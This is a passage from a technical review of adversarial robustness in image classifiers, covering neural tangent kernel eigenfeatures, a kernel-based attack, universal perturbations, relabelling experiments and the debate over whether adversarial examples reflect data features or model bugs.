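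Their definitions differ slightly from those of Ilyas and colleagues. They measure a feature's usefulness by its accuracy as a classifier, and its robustness by its accuracy when an attacker targets that feature. They count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is clearly above zero, which is lenient. With two classes, a feature that is right on 30% of attacked inputs qualifies, even though the correlation between its sign and the label on those inputs is −0.4.

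### Small eigenvalues and steep gradients

The linear kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′ shows why small eigenvalues make features fragile. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, so that K = XXᵀ. The vector Xᵀv_i has length √λ_i, since its squared length is v_iᵀXXᵀv_i = λ_i. Writing it as √λ_i·u_i, with u_i a unit vector, turns the eigenfeature into

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (v_iᵀY/√λ_i)·(u_i·x).

Its gradient is the same at every input and has length

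|v_iᵀY|/√λ_i.

If the inputs are centred, λ_i equals N·s_i², where s_i is the standard deviation of the data along u_i. The factor v_iᵀY equals √N times the correlation between the label and u_i·x.

Suppose two directions have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. The gradients of their features have lengths 0.5/10 = 0.05 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both features' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, so they contribute equally to clean predictions. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the first direction shifts its feature by 0.005, while one of the same length along the second shifts its feature by 0.5, a full standard deviation. The whole model's gradient points almost exactly along the second direction, so an attacker gains little by perturbing the first.

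Label noise makes this worse. Independent errors with standard deviation σ add about σ² to every (v_iᵀY)², whatever the eigenvalue, so they add

σ²·(1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_N)

to the squared length of the gradient. When N is well below d and the inputs have equal variance in every direction, each λ_i is about d, and the noise contributes about σ√N to the sensitivity, the same order as for random features.

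A large eigenvalue does not guarantee robustness. If the data has equal variance in every direction, all the eigenvalues are similar and the top eigenfeatures are as fragile as the rest. Whether the top eigenfeatures are more robust therefore depends on the variance differing strongly between directions, as it does in images.

Other kernels have no such exact formula, but Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) proved an upper bound in *Robust Feature Inference*. For a smooth enough NTK and a fixed budget, an attack changes the i-th eigenfeature by at most a constant times 1/λ_i. This limits the change in features with large eigenvalues but does not show whether features with small eigenvalues change much, so it only partly proves their claim that robust features lie at the top of the spectrum. The bound also applies to the absolute change, while a flipped prediction depends on the change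 relative to the feature's own size. They tested the pattern on a linear model with 1,000 Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions, where one direction had 32% more variance than the others. Features with larger eigenvalues did change less.

### Measurements on digits, cars and planes

Tsilivis and Kempe computed eigenfeatures for classifying the ten MNIST digits and for distinguishing cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They used the kernels of fully connected networks with one to five layers and convolutional networks with one or two. The kernel matrix for cars and planes covered 10,000 training images. For MNIST, the main text gives 50,000 images and the appendix 10,000. They plotted the first 100 eigenfeatures of each kernel by accuracy on held-out images and by accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for cars and planes.

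Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, on both datasets and for all the kernels, but many of the first 100 were useful and not robust. The leading features were also fairly consistent across architectures. Tsilivis and Kempe displayed the gradients of features as images to see what the features respond to. For a picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour, and the fifth seemed to represent horizontal edges. The gradients of the useful, non-robust features looked like random patterns.

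These are tendencies in scatter plots, without a summary statistic, and a one-step attack can overestimate the robustness of a nonlinear feature. The MNIST results also need careful interpretation, because a single eigenfeature can predict at most two of the ten digits, which limits its accuracy to about 20%. The eigenfeature multiplies a fixed list of ten numbers, v_iᵀY, by a number that depends on x, so the position of the largest entry depends only on the sign of the multiplier.

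The spectrum also determines the order of learning. Under gradient descent from zero with a small learning rate η, the i-th eigenfeature at time t has reached a fraction

1 − exp(−η·λ_i·t)

of its final size. In the two-direction example the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000. When the robust feature is 99% complete, the fragile one has reached 0.05%. Tsilivis and Kempe saw the corresponding change in wide networks, whose loss gradients went from coherent images early in training to something like noise later. They suggest that this explains why networks trade robustness for accuracy as training goes on.

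### An attack that needs no trained model

The NTK that stands in for a wide network in the lazy regime depends on the architecture but not on the particular random weights. Tsilivis and Kempe used this to attack a network without looking at it. The gradient of the kernel machine after training time t is

∇f_t(x) = ∇K(x, X)·K⁻¹(I − exp(−η·t·K))Y,

and the best one-step perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget is −ε·y·sign(∇f_t(x)), where y is the correct label. An attacker who knows the architecture and has the training data can compute this before anyone trains the network. It takes no access to the weights, no queries and no substitute model.

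They tested the attack on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden neurons, training only the first layer, with three random starts for each dataset. The kernel of these networks is

K(x, x′) = x·x′·(1/2 − a/(2π)),

where a is the angle between x and x′ in radians. The gradients of the network and the kernel machine stayed closely aligned throughout training. The kernel's perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as perturbations computed from the network itself, and both eventually drove it to 0%. For the gradient comparison, Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the network's output before training, because the kernel formula assumes a start from zero.

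The survey *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) states that this attack performs almost as well as projected gradient descent and transfers strongly between models. This claim goes beyond the experiment, which compared the attack with the one-step gradient attack on wide two-layer networks. Tsilivis and Kempe call for a study across more architectures and datasets. The survey also describes the attack as the only prevailing one based on the NTK apart from neural tangent generalization attacks, which alter training data so that models trained on it do badly on clean data.

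For nearly perpendicular inputs, the angle a is close to π/2 and the kernel is about x·x′/4. The gradient after full training is then close to a multiple of α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N at every input. The same weighted sum gives random-feature models their universal direction. So the formula should also yield a universal perturbation, up to sign, for a network before it is trained. Tsilivis and Kempe computed a separate perturbation for each image and did not test this.

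### Where the lazy regime ends

The lazy regime doesn't begin at any particular width. Hou and colleagues use a bound on the gap between a deep ReLU network and its kernel machine that shrinks with the width m only as m^(−1/12)·√(log m). If the unstated constant is 1 and the inputs have length at most 1, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would take about 10^22 neurons per layer. The agreement at 1,000 neurons shows that the bound is very pessimistic for shallow networks with a small learning rate.

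In practice, large learning rates and ordinary width-to-depth ratios take a network out of the kernel regime, and its kernel then changes during training. Cagnetta and colleagues report that, in several studies of standard architectures, the kernel changes rapidly at first and then only in scale, long before the loss has converged. They suggest that a kernel computed after a few epochs may describe the final network better than the infinite-width kernel does. An attack based on that later kernel could still work, but the attacker would have to train a network first.

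### Keeping only the robust features

If robust features are at the top of the spectrum, deleting everything below them seems like an easy way to make a model robust. This works in the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates, where a classifier that ignores the fragile coordinate is far more robust.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested on their kernels whether robust features are enough by themselves to make a model robust. They ranked the eigenfeatures by measured robustness instead of by eigenvalue, which should favour the idea, and built a series of models that kept the r most robust ones with their original eigenvalues. They attacked each model directly, with one-step and ten-step attacks, and also with perturbations computed for the full kernel machine. On cars against planes, some of the reduced models gained robustness, and an intermediate value of r worked best. On MNIST, no value of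 r gave a model that was both reasonably accurate and robust. They concluded that the robust features of a standard model are unlikely to be enough by themselves.

The test does not rule out every selection of features, because it scores them one at a time, and a set of individually robust features may not be the best set for joint prediction. It also keeps the features fixed, whereas adversarial training can change them.

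Singh and colleagues found similar limits in trained networks. They took the outputs of the last hidden layer, computed the eigenvectors of their covariance, and for each class kept the ten that scored highest on

(eigenvalue)·(overlap with the class's output weights)².

The overlap is there because a direction with high variance helps only if the classifier uses it. They then projected the output weights onto the selected eigenvectors. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD training and TRADES are forms of adversarial training, and the "robust" images come from the dataset of Ilyas and colleagues.

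| Training | Clean, before → after | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 4.4% | 0.4% → 9.7% |
| Ordinary, on "robust" images | 78.7% → 78.8% | 1.3% → 7.0% | 9.6% → 11.0% |
| PGD training | 83.5% → 83.2% | 42.2% → 43.3% | 54.6% → 55.0% |
| TRADES | 81.2% → 80.7% | 51.9% → 53.5% | 59.9% → 61.3% |

The projection adds no computation at prediction time, so a gain of about a point on an adversarially trained network is worth having. But it does not make an ordinary network robust, because it changes only the last layer and an attacker can still exploit everything the earlier layers amplify. When Singh and colleagues projected the second-to-last layer instead, the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network fell from 42.2% to 36.1%.

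Early stopping is a gentler form of truncation, because the features with small eigenvalues have not had time to grow. Hou and colleagues' early-stopping guarantee relies on this filtering. They also prove that the smallest eigenvalue of a deep ReLU tangent kernel is proportional to the smallest distance between two training points, up to constant factors. To fit two close neighbours with different label errors, the model must change sharply between them, and it learns the eigenfeatures that do this last. The lower bound on the risk of an exact fit holds once the training time exceeds N^(1 + 6/d). For 10,000 points in ten dimensions and a target function as smooth as the kernel's own functions, the best stopping time is around 120 and the lower bound sets in around 2.5 million, ignoring constants, so the stopping time need not be precise to avoid the lower bound.

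This success is consistent with the failure on MNIST. In the setting of Hou and colleagues, the true function is smooth and the labels are noisy, so the late eigenfeatures mostly fit errors and removing them does little harm. MNIST has few label errors, and its less robust features seem to carry information that the classifier needs.

Hou and colleagues also show that a model can have good test accuracy and still keep its fragile part. They use a kernel from earlier work by Haas and colleagues, which adds a very narrow spike to the NTK. The spikes around different training points barely overlap, so each one can fit the noise in its own point's label while the rest of the prediction stays smooth. As N grows, the ordinary test error goes to zero even though the model fits every noisy label. But the adversarial risk still grows at least as fast as their lower bound for the plain NTK, because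 an attacker only has to move an input onto a spike.

### The kernel during adversarial training

If selecting among fixed features is not enough, adversarial training must change the features themselves. To see how, Tsilivis and Kempe left the lazy regime and trained convolutional networks in the ordinary way and adversarially, with three layers for MNIST and six for all ten classes of CIFAR-10. During 200 epochs they repeatedly computed the NTK at the current weights on one batch of a few hundred images. They compared two kernel matrices A and B by

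1 − Tr(ABᵀ)/(‖A‖_F·‖B‖_F),

which ignores overall scale and measures how far the kernel has rotated.

In both kinds of training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training it rotated further but settled much earlier, after a few epochs. Its norm also grew far less, ending orders of magnitude smaller than under ordinary training. Tsilivis and Kempe find this plausible, since a kernel measures similarity between inputs and a robust model should give more conservative estimates of similarity.

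They also tracked how much of the kernel's squared norm came from its 20 largest eigenvalues. This share was larger under adversarial training than under ordinary training and stayed larger, which they interpret as greater reliance on robust features. This interpretation relies on the earlier finding for fixed kernels, because they did not measure the robustness of individual eigenfeatures of the adversarially trained kernel. One exception suggests that the share is related to robustness. When they trained on MNIST against only a one-step attack, the share fell below its level under ordinary training. They think this is related to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones.

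The kernel stops rotating early in training, which suggests that most of adversarial training might work with a frozen kernel. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Tsilivis and Kempe replaced the network with its linearisation at the start of training, after 25 epochs or after 50, and continued adversarial training on the linear model. Training stagnated compared with training the full network, though it did not collapse. The gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they linearised, so the first epochs, when the kernel is still rotating, appear to matter most for robustness.

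Adversarial training on a fixed kernel may even reduce robustness if it continues long enough. Hou and colleagues report a 2025 result by Fu and Wang showing this for very wide networks in the NTK regime.

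## What information universal perturbations carry

The eigenfeatures of a kernel machine come from an explicit formula, so one can measure how useful and robust each one is. The content of a deep network's universal perturbation is harder to determine because the perturbation is found by search. One hypothesis is that it adds non-robust features of some class to every image. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness research, takes the existence of universal perturbations as one sign that deep classifiers rely on simple, brittle features of the data. If that is right, a new network should be able to learn the classes from universal perturbations, as networks did from per-input perturbations in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

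### Relabelling with universal perturbations

Park and colleagues ran this test in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using targeted perturbations, each of which pushes images towards one chosen class. They computed each perturbation by projected gradient descent on the average loss for its class. Most of their experiments used ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones such as birds, trucks and fruit. The attacked network, a ResNet-18, classified 95.7% of clean test images correctly. The perturbations were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 6, about 3% of the norm of a mid-grey image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

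As in the original experiment, they labelled each perturbed image with its target class and tested new networks on clean images. A universal perturbation does not fool the network on every image, so they kept only the images on which it worked and shrank the per-input dataset to the same size. They kept the new labels uniform and independent of the original ones, so random guessing would score 10%.

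| Dataset and budget | Universal | Per-input |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ2, ε = 6 | 23.2% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 26.5% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 1 | 23.3% | 64.3% |

Each score is the best from a grid of training settings, which slightly inflates the scores in both columns. In the first row, universal perturbations raised the score above the 10% baseline by about a fifth as much as per-input perturbations did. Even a ResNet-18 with fixed random features, in effect a convolutional random-feature model, scored more than 30%, presumably after training on correctly labelled images.

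Scores this low could come entirely from robust features that leaked into the perturbations. Park and colleagues checked this on the ℓ∞ version, where the score was 26.5%. When they shifted the labels cyclically, so that robust features pointed to the wrong class, new networks still scored 19.1%. This is the best evidence that universal perturbations contain some non-robust features. A second check was less decisive, because a linear classifier that used the features of an adversarially trained network and was trained on the relabelled images scored 22.3%, which is most of the 26.5%.

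Multiplying a universal perturbation by larger and larger factors made an ordinary network predict the target class more and more often, but did not change an adversarially trained network's predictions at any scale. If the perturbation had contained a weak copy of a robust feature, amplifying it should eventually have changed the adversarially trained network's predictions too.

### Whether reused vectors explain the low score

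The per-input dataset contains a different perturbation for every image, whereas Park and colleagues reused each universal perturbation for a whole batch. A new network could therefore fit the universal dataset by recognising a few fixed patterns, without learning anything else about the classes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) shows that added patterns can interfere with learning. It uses only linear classifiers to construct perturbations that stop deep networks from learning useful features of the perturbed images, though the networks still learn from any clean images in the same dataset.

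But the new classifier can score well even with a small number of vectors. Suppose it simply predicts the sign of an input's inner product with one fixed vector. If the inputs are Gaussian and the true labels follow a linear rule w*·x, its score is determined by the vector's direction. It is right on 86% of clean inputs when the cosine between the vector and w* is 0.9, on 67% when it is 0.5 and on 53% when it is 0.1.

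The first theory by Kumano and colleagues covers two-layer networks with nearly perpendicular training inputs. The decision boundary of such a network is linear, so every ℓ2 perturbation is the same vector up to sign, and the relabelled dataset contains only two distinct perturbations. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, they added perturbations to 10,000 images of pure noise and trained a second network on the result. It classified 99% of the first network's training data correctly, compared with 50% for a network trained on noise without perturbations. With only 100 noise images, accuracy was 65%, because the random backgrounds had not averaged out.

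The best evidence for deep networks comes from Park and colleagues, who optimized each perturbation for K images and varied K. Setting K = 1 gives the ordinary per-input attack.

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The 60 ImageNet classes contain about 78,000 training images, at roughly 1,300 per class. If each group of 16 images got its own vector, the dataset would still contain several thousand distinct vectors before filtering, but the score at K = 16 had already fallen by more than half. Adding more distinct universal perturbations also raised the score only marginally. The number of vectors therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

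Per-input perturbations with half the budget scored 76.6%, while vectors shared by two images scored 57.1% at the full budget. Dividing the budget between images therefore does not explain much of the drop, and something useful is lost when one vector has to work on several images at once.

Universal perturbations that differ as vectors can still contain much the same patterns. Park and colleagues computed several perturbations for one class from different starting points, and the results looked alike. A penalty intended to make them more diverse mostly rearranged the same patterns. Cosines between pixel vectors are a poor measure of shared content, since a detailed pattern and a shifted copy of it can be nearly perpendicular. The small cosines that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found between their perturbations are therefore weak evidence of the diversity they inferred.

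Training the network to distinguish the six subclasses of each class, and targeting these separately, did produce clearly different patterns, with a distinct one for each kind of bird. However, increasing the visual variety of the perturbations had little effect on the relabelling score. Computing each perturbation from images of a single class gave a score of 23.9%, and using a single subclass gave 27.1%, so the variety of the source images is not the main obstacle either.

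### Recognisable patterns

When magnified, per-input perturbations look like noise, whereas universal ones often contain recognisable pieces of the target class, such as the head of a bird. Park and colleagues tested whether these pieces make the perturbation effective. They cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation, used each patch alone, and measured how often the network predicted the target class. For ℓ2 perturbations, they first scaled the patches to equal ℓ2 norm so that differences in strength would not affect the comparison. The most effective patches were the ones that, judged by eye, looked most like the target class, a property they call semantic locality.

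The rest of the perturbation also contributes. For ℓ∞ perturbations, replacing the weak patches with copies of the strongest ones lowered the success rate, so the patches must interact.

In their second test, they shifted perturbations across 256 test images, wrapping the edges around. Per-input perturbations fell to the 10% chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels, but universal ones kept working on a substantial share of images. They call this spatial invariance and give an informal argument for it. Suppose that δ works on most images, including shifted ones, and that shifting a whole image does not change the network's prediction. Adding δ to a shifted image and then shifting the sum back gives the original image plus a shifted copy of δ. The network still predicts the target class, so the shifted copy is also universal.

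Spatial invariance follows largely from universality, so it is weak evidence that the perturbation contains features of the class. Semantic locality is better evidence, but perturbations that looked more like the class did not carry more usable information. The patterns became clear only when K reached about 64, by which point the relabelling score had dropped to around 20%. The patches and the scaling test together suggest that some non-robust features are faint versions of things people can recognise.

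### How the network responds to the image and the perturbation

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) measured how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to the network's output. They fed VGG-19 the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded the logits, the scores (one per class) that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. They then computed the correlation, across classes, between the logits of the sum and those of each part.

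To check the method, they summed 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases.

For a universal perturbation targeted at "sea lion", the perturbed image's logits correlated more strongly with the perturbation's logits than with the clean image's, where the correlation was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the image, but less strongly. With per-input perturbations, the logits still followed the clean image more closely, even though the predicted label had changed. Zhang, Benz and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that images act like noise to them. The main analysis uses one image and one target class, with further cases in a supplement.

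In a linear classifier without a bias term, the logits of a perturbed image are exactly the image's logits plus the perturbation's logits. If the two sets of logits are uncorrelated and the perturbation's have twice the standard deviation of the image's, the perturbed image's logits have a correlation of 0.89 with the perturbation's and 0.45 with the image's. To lower the image's correlation to 0.1, the perturbation's logits would need about ten times the standard deviation of the image's. But the best perturbation direction in such a classifier is the same for every image, so universal and per-input perturbations would give the same correlations. The difference between them in VGG-19 must therefore come from nonlinearity.

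If images act like noise, an attacker should be able to compute a universal perturbation from almost any photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed perturbations from ImageNet and from three unrelated collections. For each collection, the perturbations made GoogLeNet predict the target class on between 58.9% and 60.0% of ImageNet test images, averaged over eight targets. White images and Gaussian noise worked less well, so the comparison with noise has limits. The images used to compute a perturbation apparently need some of the structure of real photographs.

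"Feature" here means something the network responds to strongly, whether or not it is useful for describing the data. The transfer results suggest that much of what the network responds to in a universal perturbation is specific to that network. A "sea lion" perturbation computed on VGG-16 made that network predict "sea lion" on 82.9% of images and the closely related VGG-19 on 13.7%. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 predicted "sea lion" on at most 0.03% of images, although the perturbation changed their labels on 37% to 54%. If it had contained the patterns that networks generally use to recognise sea lions, more of those changed labels should have been "sea lion". Park and colleagues likewise found that targeted universal perturbations transferred less well than per-input ones for every class they tested.

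How strongly a network responds to a perturbation is a poor guide to how much a new network can learn from it. Universal perturbations dominate the logits but gave a relabelling score of 23.2%, while per-input perturbations have little effect on the logits by themselves and gave 74.5%.

### One vector as a summary of the training set

Kumano and colleagues proved that, in wide two-layer networks, a perturbation points along a weighted sum of the training inputs, each signed by its label, plus a bounded remainder.

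In the lazy regime, nearly every hidden neuron stays active on the same inputs throughout training, so each update on training point xₖ adds a multiple of yₖxₖ to the weights of nearly the same neurons, those active at xₖ. The gradient at another input x sums the weights of the neurons active at x. With ReLU, xₖ therefore contributes to the gradient in proportion to the share of neurons active at both inputs. The rest of the gradient comes from the random initial weights.

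For inputs of length √d and the random biases in the theorem, this share is 1/2 when the two inputs are identical and 1/3 when they are perpendicular, and it never falls below 1/4. So with the simplest loss, which is linear in the output, no training point has more than twice the weight of any other. With many nearly perpendicular training inputs, the weighted sums at different inputs point in almost the same direction, so the per-input perturbations are nearly universal when the remainder is small.

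The theorem allows any data distribution, any training time and any budget, but it has several restrictions:

- The network has two layers and two classes, with a ReLU or leaky ReLU activation. Only the hidden weights and biases train.
- The attack is a single gradient step.
- With the linear loss, the width must exceed d²·(T₁ + T₂)², up to constants and logarithms, where T₁ and T₂ are the training times of the original and the new network.

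For images with 784 pixels and training times of 10 each, the last condition requires about 250 million neurons if the constants are 1. In the simulations with high-dimensional Gaussian data, about 100 neurons were enough.

The remainder has length at most of order one, up to logarithmic factors. The weighted sum can reach order T₁√d, but only if the signed inputs reinforce each other. With perpendicular inputs and random labels, the sum is shorter by a factor of √N, so training has to run longer before the sum dominates the remainder.

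Kumano and colleagues write that a single perturbation may contain information about the entire training set. How much of it one can recover depends on the number of training examples, N. For example, if v = y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N, with random inputs and random labels, one can guess each label from the sign of v·xₖ. In 10,000 dimensions, this recovers practically all the labels when N is 100, 84% when N is 10,000 and 54% when N is a million. When there are far more examples than dimensions, the guesses are little better than chance, and v contains little more than the difference between the class averages.

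The vector that Vardi and colleagues used to flip two-layer ReLU networks' classifications of their training points has the same form as that difference. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to test inputs, for data that form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. It proves that gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new points well but can be fooled by a perturbation much shorter than √d. The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so, up to sign, the same one works for every test input and every network that training might produce. The proof applies outside the lazy regime, so the shared direction is unlikely to be an artefact of kernels.

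The conditions are hard to meet at finite sizes. With d = 10,000, exactly perpendicular cluster centres and a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate within each cluster, they allow at most 26 clusters. Raising the standard deviation to 1 makes them impossible to meet at this dimension.

Kumano and colleagues say that, besides width, the main limitation of their theory is that it covers only two-layer networks. In their theory, a perturbation contains sums of raw inputs, but deep networks build higher-level features that an attack may exploit. Nobody appears to have published an extension of the theory to deeper networks.

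### Why deep networks might behave differently

In these simple models, one vector contains most of the information a linear classifier needs. Universal perturbations of deep image classifiers contain some usable signal, but much less than per-input perturbations do. One likely reason is that deep networks use features whose gradients change direction from one image to the next.

An example shows how a fixed vector loses such features. Let u be the component of the input along some direction, with a standard normal distribution, and let the true label be positive when |u| exceeds 0.67, which makes the classes equally common. The attacker can move each input by at most 0.5 and is given a random target label for it. If the attacker sees the input, it pushes u away from zero for a positive target and towards zero for a negative one. A learner trained on unlimited perturbed inputs, labelled with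 their targets, then predicts "positive" when |u| exceeds 0.5 and is right on 88% of clean inputs.

A universal attacker must apply the same shift to u at every input. For a positive target, the best choice is to add or subtract 0.5. For a negative target, no fixed shift helps. The learner then predicts "positive" when u exceeds 0.25, and is right on only 60% of clean inputs. With the same budget, the universal perturbation carries some information about u but none about |u|.

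Object position is another difference. If birds are equally likely to appear anywhere in a photograph, averaging many bird photographs leaves an almost uniform colour, and a signed sum of raw images would contain no bird's head. A convolutional network detects a pattern at any position, so a search can find a perturbation made of such patterns. A theory about sums of raw inputs does not describe these patterns, which summarize what the network's hidden layers respond to.

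The new model's ability to use the signal also matters. In Kumano and colleagues' theory, the second network has the same simple form as the first, and the theorem concerns their agreement on inputs far from the decision boundary. Park and colleagues measured ten-class accuracy on all test images. When they trained only a linear classifier on the features of an ordinary network, the ℓ∞ universal dataset gave 36.9%, compared with 26.5% for a network trained from scratch. The comparison is uneven because the ordinary network learned its features from correctly labelled images, but it does show that training from scratch misses some of the information in the perturbations.

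Results from linear models do not always hold for real images. According to *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on Gaussian data even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data so that almost all of it is effectively mislabelled. This result does not hold for CIFAR-10.

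Random-feature models would allow a direct test, because the activation controls how much of the output is linear. With a tanh activation, many more features than input dimensions, and relatively few training points, universal and per-input perturbations should give nearly equal relabelling scores. With an even activation such as t² or the cosine, the universal score should be much lower. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

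## Whether adversarial examples come from the data or from the model

Networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples can still classify clean images, so some perturbations must contain patterns that predict the class. This leaves open whether all of them do, and how much of a network's vulnerability comes from the data. There are three main explanations:

- Perturbations exploit predictive patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed. A perturbation computed for one network should then often fool others, and a new network should be able to learn the classes from such perturbations.
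- Perturbations exploit accidents of one trained model, usually called bugs. They should then fail on a retrained network, and a new network should learn nothing useful from them.
- Perturbations exploit interference between features that a network stores in too few dimensions. Networks that crowd more features together should then be more fragile, and attacks should transfer between networks that arrange their features alike.

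More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network, but the difference between them matters for making models robust. If bugs were the only cause, reducing overfitting might be enough, as Engstrom and colleagues note. But if the data contain useful patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, a model that relies on them is vulnerable even if it has no bugs.

### Perturbations without usable features

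An attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations without such clues. Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks f₁, …, f₁₀ on CIFAR-10 and attacked another network f by minimizing

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class).

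The first term pushes f towards the target class, while the second keeps the ten other networks predicting the correct class. Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and used them in the relabelling experiment with shifted targets. In the table, an attack succeeds only if the network predicts the target class. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave clean test images their true label or the shifted one.

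| Attack | Success on f | Success on a new network | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time but almost never fooled the new network. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned from the visible content of the images instead of the perturbations. So bugs exist near almost every image, within the same size limit as ordinary attacks. But Nakkiran designed the search to find bugs. The standard attack, which was not designed for that, found perturbations that transferred and that a new network could learn from.

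Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the new dataset fits their earlier finding that perturbations transfer better to architectures that learn more from them. They also argued that removing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability as long as useful non-robust features remain.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile direction by any reasonable standard. Each image is all white (pixel value +1) or all black (−1), with noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier based on average brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost all test images. After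 one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust. This parallels random-feature regression, where fitting noise also makes the model sensitive.

Formally, even this dataset has a useful, non-robust feature. One example is a function that gives the colour of the image but reverses it whenever any pixel value is above 1.1 or below −1.1. This function agrees with the colour on every image in the distribution. But an image has 3,072 pixel values, and at least one of them is almost certainly within 0.001 of the limit, so moving every pixel away from zero by 0.001 reverses the function's output. Nakkiran considers the definition of Ilyas and colleagues vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features under it. Whether a weakness belongs to the data therefore depends on which functions of the input count as features. The relabelling experiment avoids this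 problem by testing what networks learn.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned the relabelling experiment. Wallace trained a model only on unmodified, mislabelled images, and it still generalized to the original test set. Wallace therefore saw learning from adversarial examples as a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the two are alike, but took this as support for their own explanation. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field "frog". A new model trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. This works only if the first model's features were predictive.

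### Entangled features

A non-robust feature could respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to what people see, or to a small part of something they do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) say in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that features of the second kind are entangled with robust ones, such as the shape of the whole dog.

A test for entanglement used networks trained on relabelled adversarial examples, so that they would rely on non-robust features. These networks were then tested on images built to match the activations of adversarially trained networks. Only robust features should predict the label in such images, so if the two kinds of features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random target labels scored 21% to 23%, against 10% for guessing, but leaked robust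 features could explain that. With permuted labels, where robust features point to the wrong class, the scores were 11.1% to 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, networks trained with permuted labels scored 21.8% to 24.4%.

The ImageNet result is good evidence of overlap, but the CIFAR-10 result is close to chance. Both results could also be explained by the adversarially trained networks being only partly robust. Matching their activations may have copied some fragile patterns into the test images, and this experiment can't distinguish those patterns from entangled ones.

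The results also complicate the usual account of why attacks transfer between networks. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of the test images built to match another ordinary network's activations, but 79.9% of those built to match the activations of a network trained against tiny attacks (ε = 1/16 in ℓ2 norm). So networks seem to share their more robust features more than their least robust ones. Targeted attacks with an ℓ2 norm of at most 2 mostly failed on other architectures when computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, but succeeded far more often when computed on the slightly robust network. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues, because a feature that withstands a perturbation of length 1/16 can still be non-robust at length 2.

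### Outside supervised classification

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a real feature of images should help any method that learns from images. They built one training set to match the activations of an ordinary classifier and another to match those of an adversarially trained one. On each set they trained a supervised network and three kinds of encoder that learn without labels:

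- Contrastive learning gives altered copies of the same image similar representations.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models remove added noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust features reached 0.645 with supervised learning but 0.141 with diffusion. The robust features reached 0.861 with diffusion. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method.

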